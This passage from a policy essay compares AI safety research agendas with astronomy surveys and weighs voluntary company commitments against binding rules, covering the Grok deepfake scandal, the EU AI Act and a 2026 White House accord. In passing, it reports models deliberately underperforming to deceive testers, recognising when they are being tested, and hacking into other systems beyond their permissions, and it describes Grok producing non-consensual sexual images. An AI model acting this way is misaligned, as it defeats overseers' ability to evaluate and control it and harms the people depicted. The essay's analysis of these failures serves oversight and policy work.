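| James Lind Alliance | Mostly outside funders | Ranked Top 10 | Varies by partnership | 17% of 525 priorities had funded research |
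| Decadal surveys in astronomy | Federal agencies and Congress | Ranked, by size of project | Halfway through the decade | A third on time with mostly federal money, a third later or with other money, a third never |
| Climate model experiments | Each research centre | Core experiments, then tiers | Each new round | Dozens of centres ran the core experiments |

A funder with a reason to act seems to matter most. The decadal surveys have one, and so did the charities that, unlike the eczema partnership, could put out calls for research on their own Top 10s. PERUKI's members could carry out the studies themselves. The Iranian case shows that a link to government is not enough. Fakhri and colleagues argue that priority-setting needs a plan for turning the list into research, and that broad subjects such as "cardiovascular diseases" give researchers too little to work from.

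*Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* reviews 91 exercises to set health research priorities in poorer countries, many of which had no strategy for getting the research done. The reviewers expected that such exercises would often not be repeated.

The evidence for short, ranked lists is weaker. Tatum found that higher-ranked priorities got more funding, which supports such lists, but funders may already have liked the top items. Among the children's cancer priorities, number 6 received nothing and number 12 received £5.3 million. A ranking is most useful to a funder that has already decided to follow the list but cannot afford all of it, which is the usual position of NASA and the NSF.

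Astronomers also return to their list on a fixed schedule. The review of the 2010 survey found that unforeseen constraints had slowed progress towards some of its goals (Fienberg, 2016, *Midterm Assessment of Astrophysics Decadal Survey Released*). The agencies have requested another review for the 2020s, which is to check how well their programmes match the survey's priorities (National Academies, *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy*). The reviewers may not change those priorities, which prevents disappointed astronomers from reopening the ranking every five years. The next full survey can change them, as happened when an X-ray observatory ranked near the top in 2001 fell to fourth by 2010 and a survey telescope now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory rose to first.

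Nobody has tested these features separately. The astronomers have a funder, a ranking and a review date, and their profession is small and used to sharing expensive equipment. A group that copied only the ranking might gain very little.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Astronomers can address their surveys to the agencies that will build the telescopes, but an AI safety agenda has no such audience because private companies own the leading models and most of the computing power. A government or charity can pay a university team to study deception in AI, but it cannot give that team access to a closed model's parameters unless the developer agrees.

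To manage commercial interests, the James Lind Alliance bars companies from funding a partnership if they could profit from its results. The Singapore group could not be as strict with AI companies without losing many of the people who know the most about advanced models and could act on the agenda fastest.

The climate experiments are a closer parallel to the joint tests by government AI institutes, which also depend on a common method. But climate centres routinely publish their results, and they don't lose customers when a model predicts too much warming, though it embarrasses them. An AI developer whose model does badly on a shared safety test may lose sales or attract a regulator's attention, so it has a reason to stay out of the comparison or publish only favourable results.

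AI also changes too quickly for the astronomers' timetable. Astronomers can still study the same distant galaxies if a telescope is delayed by 20 years, but an AI model may be obsolete before a two-year grant to study it ends. The Singapore group published its second edition 14 months after the first and added a new area of research. At that pace, the technology can move on and a priority can drop off the list before any funder acts on it. But many AI experiments take only weeks or months, so researchers could count the studies that followed each edition within a year or two. The count would be more useful if they first recorded which of those studies already had funding when the edition came out.

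## Voluntary adoption compared with binding rules

The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that researchers had predicted some of the previous year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that "market incentives alone were insufficient" to prevent them. Standard methods such as training a model to refuse certain requests, attacking it in tests and monitoring its output would probably have been enough in some of these cases. More research money would have made little difference, because companies were not using what researchers had already found.

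Sexual images made without consent are a good test of this claim, because the Singapore group sees a lack of adoption, rather than a lack of science, as the main obstacle to preventing them.

### Sexual images made without consent

"Nudification" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. An app called DeepNude did this in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 Stanford researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images that developers had used to train models. The following year Google, Meta, OpenAI and others agreed to child-safety principles that the non-profit Thorn had helped to write.

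A company that runs an image model on its own servers can remove abusive material from the training data, block requests to undress someone, and scan each picture before the user sees it. According to the Singapore group, most closed models from reputable developers already refuse these requests.

Elon Musk's company xAI built the chatbot Grok into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at The Verge found that it made topless clips of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. Around the end of the year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, and users needed only ordinary pictures posted online.

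Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok generated 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images in less than two weeks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based the estimate on a sample of Grok's output, so the true number could be well above or below it.

X first put the responsibility on its users, saying that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Meanwhile Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and California's attorney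 general also began an investigation. In mid-January 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

X added the safeguard about two weeks into the scandal and five months after the first public warning. Newspapers, victims and politicians were also pressing X to act, so regulators don't deserve all the credit. Since X could restrict the feature within two weeks, it had not been waiting for a scientific advance.

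The restriction was also incomplete. In February, Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images in most cases. Chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same requests. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. A month later, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

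Official enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the British investigation, nine months after it began. In December, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. She treats the Commission's investigation as a test of the Digital Services Act, because regulators who cannot act on images of child abuse are unlikely to manage more contested content.

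Legislators have since added new rules. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December, is meant to stop people from making such images, whereas the American law helps victims after publication.

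Lawsuits can also work against smaller operators. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 popular nudification websites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

The case mostly supports the Singapore group's claim, but market incentives did not fail everywhere. Google, OpenAI and Meta faced much the same market as xAI, and their chatbots refused. These companies may have had more to lose, since many of their customers are businesses and schools, while xAI had advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Voluntary standards tend to attract the companies that need them least. xAI was not among the six organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that promised the White House in September 2024 to guard against image-based sexual abuse.

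The science is also less mature for open-weight models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The Singapore group attributes the growth in abusive images partly to open models. Even if a court closes a website that runs such a model, it cannot recall the copies on people's computers.

### How well companies keep their promises

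The best evidence on voluntary promises concerns the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models before release, developing ways to mark AI-generated content, and protecting unreleased model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

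Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. On each question, a company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and none if the team found no such evidence.

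| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% |
| Average score | 53% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies with no points for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

OpenAI's score is equivalent to 25 points out of 30, and Apple's to four. The comparison is a little unfair because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The result on model weights is the most worrying, because whoever steals a model can use it without its owner's monitoring. Three questions covered the commitment on model weights, and the 16 companies earned about eight of the 48 possible points, all of which went to five companies.

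These scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. A few signatories barely develop models. A zero may therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without publishing evidence, or had little to do under it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business.

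The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and early signatories generally scored higher than late ones. Those companies may already have had large safety teams when the White House asked for the promises. Testing this would have required a record of what each company was doing before it signed.

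Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, fit each company's business, and let the public check whether companies have complied. For example, companies could publish what they did for each commitment six months after signing. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers, had earlier argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules, and the study suggests that much of that evidence will not exist without disclosure.

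Companies can fail to keep even precisely worded promises, as OpenAI's best-known pledge illustrates. In July 2023 the company said it would devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

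OpenAI's pledge specified an amount of computing power and a period for providing it, but included no yearly schedule or public accounts. So at any point in the first three years, the company could have said that most of the computing power would come later. Outsiders learned of the shortage only because employees left and talked about it.

Companies made more strongly worded commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below it. They also promised to publish a safety framework, by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by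 November 2025.

The deadline probably had some effect. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year. Publishing a framework is easier than meeting a high standard, though. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

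The frameworks scored low. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural for a field with so little experience, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The team's more serious criticism is that the wording is so vague that a reader often cannot predict what a company would do in a given situation, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment. Two of the team also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so the two documents are not fully independent sources on company practice.

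A company can also rewrite its own framework, and the Singapore group reports that some developers recently did so when a model crossed an earlier risk threshold. This may be sensible if the old threshold was badly chosen, but the company that decides whether it was also decides whether to release the model, and it earns money only if it releases.

### What voluntary rules do well

Governments can obtain promises much faster than they can pass laws. The first seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments eight months after ChatGPT came out. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not penalise developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026.

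Voluntary rules also leave room for experiment. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, focus on goals other than reducing their legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different laws. This matters most when nobody knows which method is best. If one developer looks for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning and another by examining its internal activity, researchers can learn from both, whereas a law requiring one of these methods would end the comparison early.

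A voluntary commitment can outlast a legal order. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on developers, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the commitments that companies made in 2023, although few outsiders could say how far the companies were still following them.

Legislators often build on voluntary rules, which is the strongest point in favour of such rules. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Anthropic published the first company framework for severe risks in September 2023. Two years later, California enacted SB 53, which required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, also asks companies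 to write a safety framework. Legislators had working examples to copy and could be fairly sure that compliance was possible.

Companies also gain when laws are based on voluntary frameworks, because they write the frameworks themselves. If a framework omits a risk, the law may omit it too. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that company frameworks focus mainly on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A law that copied that list would not have covered what Grok's users did.

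### How research findings gain force

If researchers found a reliable way to hide the cues that let a model recognize it is being tested, publishing the method would make it available to every developer. Using it would take time, though, and might reveal problems that delay a release. Whether developers must use it depends on the country and the kind of rule.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who should do what | By when | What follows a breach |
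|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Signatories follow detailed procedures for meeting the Act's duties | Since August 2025 | The signatory may have to prove its compliance in another way, or face the Act's penalties |
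| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Six companies set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No penalty |
| UN framework convention | An idea that Singapore has raised | States would negotiate and join a treaty | No date | Nothing decided |
| Incident-reporting pilot | Proposed by Singapore | Interested countries would agree on categories and exchange reports | No date | Nothing decided |
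| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Governments would agree on principles of human control | During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Nothing decided |

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

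The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the code of practice gives the details. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. The Commission could therefore come to expect a better way of hiding the signs that a model is being tested, without any change in the law. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death.

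OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. This arrangement gives research findings more force than any of the alternatives, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and its slow progress on Grok under a different law is a reason for caution.

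On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House accord on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole system (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents.

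The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase CBS News quoted in the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

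On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, which the original text lacked. By the end of December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

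Under the accord's dates, an auditor could start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord does not seem to require a public report, which would let outsiders compare the six companies. By Wang and colleagues' criteria, the accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, now that it has dates. It does little better at tailoring duties to each business, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same duties as OpenAI. It also gives the public few ways to check compliance.

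An auditor could still give a research finding some force. An auditor who knew that a model could detect ordinary tests might refuse to accept their results, and the directors would then have a written warning. If they ignored it and an accident followed, the warning could matter in court. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the accord, so the company behind Grok will have an auditor too. However, Mascellino's list of risks from the accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems, but not sexual images.

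Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, presented a framework convention as one of several options to explore. Garekar reports that he also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the UN's telecommunications and nuclear energy agencies as examples. He said it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. The same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a non-binding declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models.

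Treaties of this kind can take a long time to have an effect. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. They moved much faster on the ozone layer, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and binding limits on the chemicals responsible two years later. A small number of companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were expected soon. Few companies build frontier AI, which would make a treaty easier to monitor, but their governments see no substitute for it and do not want to fall behind.

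The incident-reporting pilot is more modest and could start sooner. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed it on 28 October at an online meeting of leaders. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then find a secure way to exchange it. They would consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked. The Singapore Consensus had recommended shared incident reporting three months earlier, but the idea is older and Wong may have taken it from elsewhere.

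Wong wants incident reports to include near misses, and points out that businesses and governments that use AI also encounter serious failures. Reports from these users could partly address the problem that developers have reason to hide their own failures. A hospital whose AI agent nearly deleted its records, for example, has much less reason to protect the developer.

Wong's model is aviation, where legal penalties encourage voluntary reporting. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, but only because they could otherwise lose their licences. The same offer would give no such reason to an AI developer that faces no penalty.

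On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that governments agree to always keep humans in control of AI. According to his office, the Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. If other governments also wait for agreed principles, a country that wants weak ones could delay their legislation by negotiating slowly.

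### The danger of fixing poor tests in law

Binding rules can make matters worse if legislators choose the wrong method. The Singapore group calls AI auditing immature and describes benchmarks that developers soon improve on, game and exhaust. A law that named the best safety tests of 2024 would now require developers to run tests that some models can recognise. Developers who passed could publish the certificate and would have less reason to look for better tests.

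For about twenty years, the EU approved new car models with a laboratory test that used the same fixed pattern of speeds, which everybody in the industry knew. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official test and reduce emissions during it. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on American roads. The EU added road tests in 2017.

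Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A fixed and predictable test is a weakness in both cases. The binding rule was still useful, because the legal limit gave American officials grounds to act, and the affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. The officials also had help from university researchers in West Virginia, who had fitted ordinary cars with measuring equipment and tested them on the road. Outsiders can do this with any car they can borrow, but they need the developer's permission to examine a closed AI model in the same way.

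One solution is to put the duty in the law and leave the method to guidance that officials can change. The EU has done this with its code of practice and the phrase "state of the art". But companies and officials can argue about what the phrase means. Stelling and colleagues criticise company frameworks because nobody can tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment, and a vague law has the same fault. A developer that runs an outdated test may claim that experts still disagree about the new one, which will often be true in a young field.

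A law can also be passed before the standards it depends on are ready. The AI Act has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and companies were supposed to follow technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. Partly for this reason, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules by up to 16 months, and companies that had prepared early gained little by doing so.

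Companies went from no published frameworks to at least 12 in just over two years, but the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to learn which methods work. This is mixed support for the case for delaying legislation until methods improve, which depends on voluntary practice to produce the better methods. Legislating now relies on officials being able to revise their guidance as fast as the technology changes. The Singapore group revised its agenda in only 14 months, but it didn't have to consult every affected company or defend the result in court.

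Whether a binding rule is better than voluntary adoption probably depends on the subject. A binding rule suits hosted image generators because methods for blocking prohibited images exist, most leading companies already use them, and a regulator can check the result by typing a request. The rule could forbid the output and let each company decide how to prevent it. In contrast, a compulsory pass mark on tests for loss of control would create false confidence, because nobody knows which test would give a reliable warning. Requiring developers to disclose which tests they ran, and how, carries much less risk. Casper and colleagues defended this kind of process rule in the dispute over evidence.

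Open-weight models fall between these two. Experiments with filtering dangerous biology out of training data have had mixed results, so a law that required filtering today might force developers to spend heavily on a method that fails at scale. A law could instead require developers to try to restore the dangerous knowledge before release and report how much effort it took. That would be useful whichever method turned out best.

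### What researchers want companies to disclose

In its conclusion, the Singapore group writes that scientists "will need help from the policy community". In particular, it wants governments to set up ways of making frontier developers report evidence about their systems, which the group's own research depends on.

Several items on the Singapore group's list, including data filtering and evaluation awareness, are hard to study without company records. The group also wants basic figures on how much developers use AI to do their own research and to supervise other AI systems, and only the developers have those figures.

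Existing rules only partly meet this request. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report on each covered model but publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the office may learn much that university researchers never see. Under the White House accord, the auditors' findings would go to company directors. Singapore's pilot would collect reports from more sources, but governments have not yet decided whether scientists could read them.

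Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would help people who want to make one, and a description of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. But many of the missing facts would be harmless to publish, such as the share of training data a filter removed or the number of hours outside testers had with a model. A government could require developers to publish these and give approved researchers access to the rest in a secure facility, which the Singapore group already lists as a research priority. This would add little work for developers, since they must already have most of the figures.
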